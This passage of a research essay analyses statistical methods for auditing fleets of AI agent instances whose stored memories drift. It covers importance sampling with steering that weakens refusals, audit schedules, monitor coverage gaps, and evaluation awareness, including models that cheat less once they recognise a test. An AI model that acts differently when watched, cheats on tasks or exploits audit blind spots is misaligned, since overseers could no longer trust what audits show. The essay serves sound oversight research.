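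Jones and colleagues acknowledge that with only ten points, the forecast depends on which queries happen to be in the sample, and that the sample may not reach the extreme part of the distribution. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and they always drew the sample and the later queries from the same source.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method assumes that the line stays straight all the way to the forecast and that the sample includes the kinds of input that will score highest later. The second assumption is harder to meet in a fleet.

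### Probabilities too small to count

The first step of the method takes many runs. If an instance misbehaves on a probe once in 10,000 runs, 500 runs have only a 5% chance of showing it. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by drawing answers from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correcting the estimate for the difference.

Angell and colleagues make the less safe version by *activation steering*, which alters the model's internal signals while it writes. For harmful requests, they weaken the signal associated with refusing. For each of *k* answers from the steered model, they calculate how likely the ordinary model was to write the same text. The estimate is

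(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*),

where *h* is 1 if answer *xᵢ* is harmful and 0 otherwise, *P* is its probability under the ordinary model, and *Q* is its probability under the steered one.

Suppose steering makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, raising the overall chance of a harmful answer from one in 10,000 to one in ten. Out of 500 steered answers, about 50 will be harmful. Each gets a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. In practice the weights are unequal, which makes the estimate noisier, but Angell and colleagues could still estimate probabilities of about this size with 500 samples. Overall, they matched the results of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

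The correction works only if the steered model can produce every harmful answer that the ordinary model can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing in some of the ordinary model's probabilities or by switching back to the ordinary model partway through an answer. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they are less like the ones the ordinary model would give, so the estimate becomes less stable. The type of steering also has to suit the behaviour. Weakening refusals would probably do little to reveal an office assistant that approves invoices without checking them, since it has no reason to refuse an invoice.

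Their results also show how much a probe's wording matters. They had another model reword each request in 25 ways that kept its meaning and used no tricks to get around refusals. For one request, the most effective rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. The lower figure is far too small to check by repeating the request, but the difference is large enough that an auditor should give every instance the same wordings, preferably several.

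### Estimates without access to the weights

Steering requires access to the model's weights, which a company renting a model usually doesn't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. It measures how often a model produces extremely long answers, a costly fault, by working up to the extreme cases in stages.

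To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort gives answers of at least 20,000 tokens, researchers started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, which all had at least 878 tokens. They made small random changes to these prompts, keeping a change only if the answer stayed above that length, until they had 1,000 prompts again. They then repeated the process. The longest tenth of answers had at least 1,719 tokens in the second set and at least 8,118 in the third. In the fourth set, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability that a random prompt produces such an answer is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The procedure used 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

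The method needs a graded measure of severity, such as length, because a yes-or-no result would not guide the search. The probabilities it estimates also depend on how the prompts are made. Eshra and colleagues generated prompts from the vocabulary of a small open model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use. They checked four sets of estimates against plain sampling, but have not validated the method for much rarer events.

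### Applying the methods to instances

None of these studies measured instances with separate memories, so the rest of this argument extends their methods and has no published test. An auditor can swap the roles of query and instance by keeping the probe fixed, drawing instances at random, and measuring each one's elicitation probability on that probe. The auditor then uses the ten highest scores to forecast the score of the worst instance in the fleet.

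The repeated runs must not change the instance. An agent with memory may store something about each probe, so by the hundredth run the auditor would no longer be testing the original instance. The auditor should freeze a copy of the memory, start every run from it, and keep the copy away from real accounts and tools.

The probe must also include a case where the drift would show, such as an invoice from the one supplier that the office assistant no longer checks. If fewer than ten of the sampled instances ever fail the probe, the line can't be fitted as described, because an instance with no failures has no score (ln 0 is undefined).

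Chance variation in the measurements can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose all 1,000 sampled instances fail exactly 1% of the time and the auditor runs the probe 100 times on each. The ten highest measured failure rates will be 4%, 5% or perhaps 6%, and extending a line fitted to them will predict even worse instances among those not sampled. To avoid this, the auditor can retest the highest scorers and use only the new results.

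Precise scores take many runs. Measuring an elicitation probability of 0.1% to within about a third takes 10,000 plain runs per instance, or ten million for 1,000 instances. Importance sampling would reduce the total to between 500,000 and a million if it worked as well here as it did for Angell and colleagues. One steered model might serve for all the instances, since they share their weights. Even the reduced total is more than the 288,000 reads in the smallest audit of the example fleet, though the auditor could use fewer runs by stopping early on instances that are clearly not among the worst.

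The staged search of Eshra and colleagues is harder to apply to a fleet. An auditor can use it to look for bad behaviour within one instance, but not to move from a mildly drifted instance to a badly drifted one, because the fleet is a fixed set of instances. The auditor could make a worse instance by editing a copy's memory, but that instance wouldn't be part of the fleet.

### Two fleets with the same clean sample

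The forecast's reliability depends on how drift is distributed. In a first version of the example fleet, drift would vary smoothly: one instance in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, one in 1,000 has at least 1%, and the line stays straight beyond that. Each tenfold increase in the number of instances then multiplies −ln *p* by two thirds, so the forecast is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 instances and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

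If the operator counts an instance as drifted when it fails the probe more than 5% of the time, about nine instances in this fleet have drifted. A random sample of 1,000 will miss all nine about 91% of the time. In that case the auditor would find no drifted instances but could still warn the operator that the worst instance in the fleet probably fails about one run in eight. This forecast would vary between samples, mostly from about 5% to 40%, and would be too high more often than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum explain the overestimates by showing that the standard fit to ten points makes the line too steep on average.

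If 100 instances have instead stored the same faulty note and fail the probe half the time, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them. In that case, the auditor sees the same scores as before, fits the same line and makes the same forecast.

| | Smooth fleet | Fleet with a separate group |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the worst instance | 13% | 13% |
| True figure for the worst instance | about 13% | 50% |
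| Forecast number of instances failing at least half the time | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| True number | 0 | 100 |

The line predicts that only one instance in 47 million fails half the time, but in the second fleet the true share is one in 1,000. The ten points may still fit the line perfectly, in which case the auditor could not detect the error from the data. Measuring the same 1,000 instances more precisely would only make the wrong forecast look more certain. Inspecting more instances helps only by raising the chance of including a member of the group. A 95% chance requires about 2,950 instances, the same number as in an audit without a forecast.

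Choosing a method that tends to overestimate wouldn't solve this problem. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared estimators on small language models and found that the best choice depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. When the penalty was high, a method that usually overestimated could do better than a less biased one. An auditor might reasonably accept some unnecessary inspections for the same reason, but no sensible safety margin would cover an error of nearly 50,000-fold.

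### Which fleet is more likely

The good forecasting results come from tests in which the sample probably contained every important kind of input. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from the same instructions. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst of the remaining, unseen ones. They split the requests at random and had 25 rewordings of each original, so almost every original had some rewordings in both parts.

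Forecasts did worse on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest result among 2,050 others.

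They also built a test much like the second fleet. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while the 891 prompts used to check the forecast usually contained at least one. To fix this, they retrained the model so that its worst failures followed the line, which reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. But the training used examples of the rare attacks. To do the same for drifted instances, an operator would already need to have found some memories of the dangerous kind.

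The likely cause of drift in a fleet gives some indication of whether severe cases will be accompanied by milder ones. If harmless material gradually builds up in every memory, as in the experiments with frozen memories, there will probably be many mild cases for each severe one. A planted note or one supplier's invoices can instead leave an instance either affected or not, with few mild cases in between. Real fleets probably contain both kinds of drift, so a high forecast is a good reason to inspect more instances, but a low one is reassuring only about gradual drift.

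The same difficulty exists within a single model. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025), of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), imagines a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Tests that fail to convince it of the date would produce no near misses. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that importance sampling also fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. ARC hopes to estimate such risks from the model's internal activity, but in its tests on very small models, importance sampling was still more accurate. An auditor of instances has one advantage, because instances differ mainly in their stored text, and searching that text might reveal a trigger that no probe has set off.

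An auditor can also check the line against more instances, for example by fitting it to 1,000 and comparing the forecast with the highest scores among 9,000 others. If a separate group had 100 members, about nine would be among the 9,000, and their scores would be far above the line. If the group had only ten members, there would be a 39% chance that none was included, in which case the line would appear correct.

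## Repeating audits while instances keep changing

The methods above treat the fleet as fixed while the auditor works. But instances keep handling tasks and storing notes, so a fleet that was healthy in March may not be healthy in June, and the operator has to repeat the audit. The fifth premise of the argument for a modest audit is that the finding comes soon enough to act on.

The *detection delay* is the time from when the first instance drifts until an audit finds a drifted instance. A high detection probability does not guarantee a short delay. In the example fleet, one yearly audit of 3,000 instances and twelve monthly audits of 250 both have a 95% chance of finding a group of 100 drifted instances. But if the group drifts the day after the yearly audit, it goes unnoticed for at least a year, while monthly audits find it after four and a half months on average.

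### Redrawing or rotating

An auditor who can inspect 1,000 of a fleet's 100,000 instances each month could draw a fresh random sample every time. The alternative is a fixed rotation, in which the auditor shuffles the full list once, works through it in order, and starts again at the top after 100 months.

Suppose inspections are always right and only one instance has drifted. A fresh sample has a 1% chance of including it, so the average delay is 100 months. Fresh samples overlap, so some instances are inspected several times in 100 months and others never are. A rotation inspects every instance exactly once in that time, so the average delay is about 50 months.

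| | Fresh draw each month | Fixed rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One drifted instance: average delay | 100 months | 50 months |
| One drifted instance: chance that it is still unfound after 100 months | 37% | 0% |
| One drifted instance, if inspections miss 20% of cases: average delay | 125 months | 75 months |
| 100 drifted instances: chance of a find within three months | 95% | 95% |

For a group of 100, the choice between a rotation and fresh draws hardly matters, because three samples of 1,000 share few instances in a fleet this large. For a lone instance, a rotation is clearly better, but its relative advantage shrinks if inspections are unreliable, because a missed instance waits another 100 months for its next turn. If inspections caught only 10% of cases, the average delay would be about 950 months with a rotation and 1,000 with fresh draws. A fixed order also makes the next inspection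 predictable. Reshuffling the list before each pass makes it less predictable and lengthens the average delay for a lone instance only from 50 to 58 months.

Neither method finds a single drifted instance in time. A rotation would have to cover half the fleet every month to cut the average delay to one month.

### Drift that spreads

Drift may spread, for example if instances pass notes to one another. Suppose it starts in one instance of the example fleet and the number of drifted instances doubles every month, while the auditor inspects a fresh sample of 3,000 each month. If *d* instances have drifted, an audit misses them all with probability 0.97ᵈ. The probability that every audit so far has missed them is 0.97 raised to the sum of the monthly values of *d*.

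| Audit | Drifted instances | Chance that this audit finds one | Chance of a find by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 2 | 6% | 9% |
| 3 | 4 | 11% | 19% |
| 4 | 8 | 22% | 37% |
| 5 | 16 | 39% | 61% |
| 6 | 32 | 62% | 85% |
| 7 | 64 | 86% | 98% |

The chance of having found at least one drifted instance passes 95% at the seventh audit, when 64 instances have drifted. Doubling the sample to 6,000 brings this forward by only one month. If one more instance drifted each month instead, the chance would not pass 95% until the fourteenth audit, but only 14 instances would have drifted by then.

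If the auditor inspects a random 3% of the fleet each month, with inspections spread evenly over the month, the average amount of drifted operation before the first find is 1/0.03, or about 33 instance-months. This could be one instance drifting for almost three years or a hundred drifting for ten days. The average doesn't depend on how fast the drifted group grows, because slower growth delays the first find but keeps the group smaller. In one case in twenty, the total exceeds 100 instance-months.

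The operator can use this figure to test the fifth premise. A drifted instance in the example fleet shows its drift in 20 interactions a month, so 33 instance-months contain about 670 such interactions. A company can probably tolerate 670 unearned refunds before it learns of the problem, but not 670 deleted databases. Finding the first drifted instance also leaves the others in place, and their number keeps doubling while the operator looks for them.

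### How a clean result loses value

A clean audit becomes less informative over time because instances may have drifted since. Vets face the same problem when a country that was free of a disease last year has imported animals in the meantime. Martin and colleagues published a method in 2007 that handles this by updating the probability of freedom from disease after each round of surveillance.

Applied to a fleet, the method has two steps. Let *F* be the probability that the fleet is free of drift at the design prevalence, and *S* the detection probability of an audit. After a clean audit, the probability of freedom rises to

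*F* / (*F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *S*)).

If new drift has a chance *v* of appearing each month, the auditor multiplies the result by 1 − *v* for each month until the next audit.

Suppose *v* is 2% and, as in the earlier example, a clean audit has raised the probability of freedom from 50% to 95%. Without further audits, that probability falls to 75% after a year and is back at 50% after 32 months.

Regular audits stop the decline. The next table compares the steady cycles that the probabilities settle into under two schedules that inspect the same number of instances per year.

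| Schedule | Just after a clean audit | Just before the next audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 instances every month | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| 3,000 instances every three months | 99.7% | 93.8% |

With small monthly audits, the probability doesn't fall as far, but it never rises as high either. The result depends on *v*, which nobody has measured for AI instances. If *v* were 10%, the probability would fall to 84% before each monthly audit.

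The method gives too much confidence for two reasons. It assumes that new drift immediately reaches the design prevalence of 100 instances, but the first few audits are unlikely to find drift that starts in one instance and doubles. It also assumes that each clean audit is independent evidence. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that any drift is of a kind the check can't detect. An operator who starts out 50% confident that the fleet is free of drift can then never get above 83%, however many clean audits follow.

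### A running score for every instance

If a monitor already reads all traffic, the auditor does not have to wait for an instance's turn and can keep a running score for each one. A *cumulative-sum chart* does this with the score from Wald's test, in which a flag adds 3.00 and a clean read subtracts 0.0192. Instead of dropping an instance whose score is low, the chart resets any negative score to zero and continues:

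*C* = max(0, previous *C* + change from the latest read).

The auditor investigates an instance when *C* reaches a chosen limit. Without the reset, a healthy instance would accumulate a score of about −190 in a year. If it then drifted, its score would take almost five months to climb back to zero.

With a limit of 9.10, the upper limit in the earlier example of Wald's test, a drifted instance raises an alarm after about 230 reads on average, or a week's traffic. A healthy instance raises a false alarm about once every 1.6 million reads, or once every 130 years. But the operator has 100,000 charts, so the fleet produces about 60 false alarms a month.

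Raising the limit to 13.2 reduces this to about one false alarm a month and lengthens the average delay only to about 330 reads, or ten days. Each extra point on the limit divides false alarms by about 2.7 and adds only about 25 reads to the delay. If the monitor reads only a tenth of the traffic, the same 330 reads take more than three months.

These figures assume a perfect monitor and the same lapse rate in every healthy instance. As with monthly flag counts, the auditor should adjust each chart to the rate expected for the instance's kind of work.

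### Processors that silently compute wrong answers

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of such schedules on AI instances, but operators of large data centres have dealt with a similar problem in computer chips for about ten years. A few defective chips sometimes cause *silent data corruption*, in which a program finishes normally and reports no error but its result is wrong. In *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022) describe a processor at Meta that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, which caused rows to go missing from a database.

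Chips that silently corrupt data are about as common as drifted instances in the example fleet. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google and Stanford (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 5,000 defective chips per million pass the manufacturer's tests, and that about 1,000 of these (0.1% of all chips) silently corrupt data. The number that do so ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven hardware platforms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, found 361 per million among more than a million processors at Alibaba. Both figures are probably too low, because they include only chips that a test or user has caught.

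Defective chips also behave normally most of the time. When Mitra and colleagues tested processors already known to corrupt data, the median rate was about one wrong output per 1,200 hours of checking. Wang and colleagues found errors more than once a minute in half of the processor and test combinations they studied, but less than once an hour in the rarest cases. Some errors appeared only when the chip was hot. One core gave wrong results only when neighbouring cores were busy, because they heated it.

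Alibaba reports that tests before deployment found 90% of the faulty processors. Google reports that on one widely used platform, a few days of testing after installation but before use found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found 29%, checks built into important software found 10%, and investigations of crashes and other suspicious events, which Google calls forensics, found the other 49%. The figures are not directly comparable, since Google counted every kind of defective machine and Alibaba only those with silent errors. Alibaba also relied mainly on a single set of tests, and its engineers know of faulty processors that those tests miss.

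After deployment, Alibaba's engineers test machines in groups, spending about two weeks on each group and covering the whole fleet every three months. If a fault appeared at a random time and the tests always caught it, they would catch it after about six weeks on average. But some processors passed several rounds before failing one, and faulty ones still disrupted Alibaba's services between rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that services needing high reliability may have to be built to tolerate such errors.

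### Rare thorough tests and frequent short ones

Meta has compared thorough tests with short, frequent ones. The thorough tests take about a minute on average and run when a machine is out of use for maintenance. The short tests take about 40 milliseconds on average and run while a machine is doing normal work. The results below cover a large subset of the defects in one family of processors.

| | Thorough tests out of production | Short tests in production |
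|---|---|---|
| Share of all detected cases | 93% | 77% |
| Cases that only this method found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both methods found | About 6 months | About 15 days |

Meta's short, frequent tests found the shared cases twelve times sooner than the thorough tests did, but the thorough tests found more cases. The two used about the same amount of testing time. The short tests took about 100 million machine-seconds a month. The thorough tests took about 4 billion over the life of the program, or roughly 110 million a month if Meta spread them evenly over three years.

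Neither method could replace the other. Some defects appeared only after thousands of repetitions or when a machine switched between normal work and a test, so longer sessions out of production missed them. Others could be found only with tests too intrusive to run on a working machine. An auditor of AI instances could similarly combine a light check of recent interactions every few days with a full inspection of each instance a few times a year.

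The percentages leave out defects that both methods missed. If the two methods missed cases independently, their overlap would imply only about two undetected cases for every hundred detected. That is probably far too low, because Meta adapted the short tests from the thorough ones, so both are likely to miss the same defects. A later method looks for processor cores on which ordinary software fails unusually often, instead of running tests. Meta (2025) reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%. Meta has also sped up its thorough tests, which now cover the fleet every 45 to 60 days.

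*SiliFuzz* (Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google's background screening combines random choice with rotation. Only a few machines in a cluster are tested at any time. Software on each of these machines picks one of several testing tools at random and reserves four processor cores for up to two minutes. Over repeated sessions, it moves to different cores until it has covered them all. Choosing the tool at random makes a machine less likely to keep passing because the same tool cannot detect its defect. About 45% of the defective machines that SiliFuzz found had escaped every other method available to the team.

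Short sessions can take a long time to reveal a defect. Some machines failed almost immediately, while others failed only after days of processor time. At eight core-minutes per session, it takes 180 full sessions to reveal a defect that appears after one day of processor time.

### New evidence on ageing and context

A processor that passes its tests today may fail later because chips wear out. Dixit and colleagues ran the same calculation on one device every day, and the device gave the right answer for six months before it failed. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, found this pattern in graphics processors that ByteDance uses to train language models. Of the 23 defective processors whose history they traced, tests before deployment caught only 25%. Another 25% came to light within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year.

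Once a processor had begun to make errors, its error rate usually rose. The percentages are rough because there were only 23 cases, but they show that it can be wrong to assume a constant monthly chance of new faults. An auditor who did so would overestimate the risk in the quiet middle months and underestimate it later. The same could be true of AI instances if drift becomes more likely as their memories fill up.

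When engineers repeated the training work that had first raised suspicion about the ByteDance processors, some gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective processors because many errors appeared only with particular operations and input values. The team therefore replays the exact work that went wrong and compares the results with those from healthy processors. It has used this method to resolve 40 incidents.

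In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) tested more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or known to be defective. They found that a faulty processor can run the same instruction twice with the same inputs and get different answers, depending on what it was doing just before. Their tool therefore runs instructions in ordinary programs twice and compares the results. It detected 39% more defective servers than the checks already built into the same test programs.

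The researchers also tried to reproduce the errors by taking the failing instruction out of its program and running it repeatedly for 100 hours with the inputs that had caused the error. The error recurred on only one of the servers they tested this way. Similarly, a short probe that copies one bad interaction with an AI instance may miss drift that depends on the preceding conversation or retrieved notes.

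### Where the comparison breaks down

A processor's output can be checked against a correct answer. Three times five is always 15, and every SiliFuzz test comes with its expected result. Even the tool that compares two runs of an instruction relies on a healthy processor giving the same answer both times. An engineer who sees a repeatable wrong answer can therefore be almost certain that the chip is defective.

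An AI instance usually has no such reference. ByteDance could make training repeatable by fixing the random choices and the order of calculations, but this would not be enough to audit instances, because a healthy instance with its own memory may rightly answer differently from a fresh copy. Comparing how often the instance and the copy misbehave takes many more readings than comparing two numbers, so the delays measured in processor fleets probably underestimate those in AI fleets.

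Some tasks do have a reference answer. An auditor can check whether an invoice matches the order, whether an agent asked for approval before deleting a file, or whether a refund met the company's conditions. Short automatic tests could detect drift on these tasks much as they detect faults in processors.

AI instances also have an advantage over chips, because an auditor can copy them. Meta has to take a machine out of use to test it thoroughly, but an operator can copy an instance's memory and test the copy for as long as necessary while the original keeps working. The operator can also keep older copies to help find out when an instance began to drift. Suppose an audit finds a drifted instance and the operator has 24 monthly copies of its memory. The auditor can test the middle copy and then keep halving the remaining range. This identifies the month the drift began in at most five tests,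 provided that the drift persisted once it started and each test is reliable. The operator then knows which months of the instance's work to review.

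## When drifted instances are clustered, hidden or responsive to audits

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that drifted instances are scattered randomly through the fleet, that all of them are on the auditor's list, and that they behave the same whether or not anyone is checking. But drift may have a common cause that concentrates it in a few places. Some instances may be missing from the list, which would make the second premise of the argument for a modest audit false. An instance may also detect a test and act differently, which would make the fourth premise false.

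### Drift with a common cause

Many instances can pick up the same fault from a shared memory store, one customer's data, or a tool whose faulty output they have all saved. Each counts as drifted because a fresh copy with an empty memory would not show the fault.

Suppose the example fleet serves 1,000 customers with 100 instances each, and the auditor can make 3,000 ideal inspections. The table gives the detection probability for three ways of choosing which instances to inspect, depending on where the 100 drifted instances are.

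| Instances inspected | Drift scattered at random | Ten customers with ten drifted instances each | One customer with all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 drawn from the whole fleet | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 from each of 300 customers | 95% | 89% | 30% |
| All 100 from each of 30 customers | 95% | 26% | 3% |

Clustering makes no difference to a random draw of instances, because the chance of missing every drifted instance depends on how many there are, not which customers they work for. But clustering can ruin a plan that draws customers first, just as the deer survey described earlier could easily miss every infected area.

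The random draw also takes the most work of the three plans. Its 3,000 instances will belong to about 950 of the 1,000 customers, so the auditor may need 950 permissions instead of 30. An auditor who can't get that many should set a separate design prevalence for customers, as vets do for herds, and report that a problem confined to one or two customers would probably go undetected.

### Tracing from a find

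Once the auditor has found one drifted instance, clustering makes others easier to find. If all hundred drifted instances belong to one customer, inspecting that customer's other 99 instances finds 99 more, while 99 random draws would find 0.1 on average. Even if only ten of the customer's instances have drifted, the same inspection finds the other nine, about 90 times as many as random draws would.

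Tracing also lowers the share of flags that are false alarms. If a check has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only about 7% of its flags are correct when the auditor screens the whole fleet. When the auditor uses the same check on 99 neighbours, nine of which have drifted, about 89% of its flags are correct.

The auditor won't know at first what the drifted instances have in common. They can test each possible link (the customer, the memory store, the tools, the date of an update) by inspecting about 30 instances that share it with the first drifted instance they found. If a tenth of a group has drifted, 29 inspections give a 95% chance of finding another case. Testing four links takes about 120 inspections, while 120 random draws would have only an 11% chance of finding a drifted instance.

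Finding out why the first instance misbehaves is faster. If the cause is a particular stored note, software can search all 100,000 memories for it, so that kind of drift no longer requires sampling. The search will miss instances that recorded the same bad lesson in their own words, so it's worth inspecting some neighbours as well.

Auditors must exclude traced cases from the prevalence estimate. If a random sample of 3,000 contains three drifted instances and tracing adds the other 97, an auditor who pooled them would report 100 cases in 3,097 inspections, or 3.2%, when the true prevalence is 0.1%. Tracing also finds only drift related to the cases it starts from. Only further random draws or luck would reveal a second group with a different cause.

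### Instances missing from the list

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents missed up to 0.1% of their traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. Researchers who rely on customers' records usually lose far more. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the research behind OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations, excluded from most of its experiments users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data, temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, coding agents, and every conversation with an attached file. Records may also belong to someone else, as in the bank described by Srikumar and Nguyen, where several companies each hold part of the record of what an agent did and do not share it.

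A list that omits only 0.1% of the example fleet leaves out 100 instances, as many as have drifted. If the omitted instances are the drifted ones, the auditor could inspect all 99,900 listed instances and find no drift. With 3,000 inspections, the detection probability falls from 95% to 78% if half of the drifted instances are missing from the list, and to 26% if 90 of them are.

An honest report of a clean audit therefore adds the number of unlisted instances to the upper limit on drifted ones. After about 3,000 clean inspections, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 listed instances have drifted. If another 100 instances are unlisted, the limit for the whole fleet is 200. If 5% of the fleet is unlisted, or about 5,000 instances, the limit is about 5,100, and inspecting more of the listed instances will hardly lower it.

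It is hard to say whether unlisted instances are more likely to have drifted. An agent on somebody's laptop may not receive the operator's fixes, but a bank may supervise its private agents more strictly than the operator would. OpenAI expected the public WildChat collection of volunteered chats to underrepresent sensitive uses, and thought it might not reveal the failures that occur in private traffic. In the replay research, predictions of misbehaviour rates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is encouraging for estimates of a model's average behaviour, but a small group of drifted instances could be absent from the public data without changing either figure much.

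The best remedy for an incomplete list of instances is to compare it with a second list, such as billing records. An instance that uses the operator's servers appears in these records even if nobody registered it. If 1% of the instances in the billing records are missing from the auditor's list, and the two lists miss instances independently, then about 1% of the fleet is missing from the auditor's list. Instances on customers' own hardware may appear on neither list.

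Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with material that states have not declared. The IAEA, the international agency that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, limits most routine inspections to agreed points in known facilities. In states that have accepted an additional protocol, its inspectors can also selectively visit other places to look for undeclared material and take environmental samples there.

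### Private records and user reports

If a contract or privacy law prevents an auditor from reading a customer's records, a monitor on the customer's side can read them and report only the number of flags. The monitor should report a separate count for each instance, under a random label, because a customer's total can hide a drifted instance just as a fleet's total can.

Privacy tools often add random noise to such figures. With a perfect monitor and a full month's counts, noise with a standard deviation of three flags would make little difference. A cut-off of 14 would still catch a drifted instance almost nine times in ten, with very few false alarms. Suppressing small groups is much more damaging, because the group that matters contains one instance.

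Williams and colleagues removed account identifiers and reported only aggregate rates. That suited their aim of forecasting a model's behaviour, but nobody could search such data for a drifted instance. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a shared log format with privacy protections built in from the start, covering what companies record, who can see it and how long they keep it. Adding a random label for each instance would be a small change to such a format and would allow counts by instance.

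User reports can identify instances that auditors can't reach. Suppose users report 1% of the unwanted behaviour they see. Over six months, about 34 drifted instances and 173 healthy ones in the example fleet would get at least two reports. One in six of these instances has drifted, compared with one in a thousand across the fleet, so repeated reports are a good reason to inspect. A report about an instance that isn't on the list is useful even if the instance is healthy, because it shows that the list is incomplete. But a lack of reports is weak evidence that an instance is healthy, because its users may benefit from the drift.

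### When an instance recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, and how often the reasoning considered how someone was overseeing or grading the model.

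| Measure | Traditional alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Model mentions being tested | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Model considers how it is being overseen | 62–76% | 0.12% |

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six openly available models and found that internal activity in each partly distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often a model mentions tests in evaluations and in real use, warns that a model's not mentioning a test is not evidence that it is unaware of one.

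A model's ability to recognise a test matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier research in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

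Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment using a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, from a couple of days' work, tentative. If a drifted instance reacted to a probe as Fable 5.2 reacted to that line, an auditor would need 42 runs instead of eight for a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

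Anthropic's own figures also suggest this but are harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes them from the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge linked the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, Anthropic does not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

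Tests can make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which calls for the opposite response. The match between test and real cases was approximate, but an auditor who relied on this test would have overestimated how often the models ignore warnings.

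Comparing an instance with a fresh copy on the same probe removes part of this bias, because both copies may recognise the test. If recognition cuts every failure rate to a fifth, a drifted instance that would fail 34% of the time fails about 7% of the time, and a fresh copy's rate falls from 2% to 0.4%. The drift is harder to detect, but the auditor is unlikely to flag a healthy instance as drifted. The comparison becomes unreliable if the instance has kept notes about earlier audits, which is another reason to test a frozen copy and discard it afterwards.

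### Probes that resemble ordinary work

The most direct remedy is to read records of work the instance has already done. The instance could not have known which interactions the auditor would later choose, so any awareness of being monitored applies equally to all of them. The disadvantage, as described earlier, is that the auditor must wait for an occasion when the drift shows.

As a compromise, auditors can replay past work. When Williams and colleagues took real conversations and had GPT-5.2 write only the next reply, all three measures of awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because they act on files and websites that have since changed. The team used a language model to imitate the tools' responses in past coding sessions, then used another model to pick the real session from a pair. The second model picked the imitation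 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the team gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

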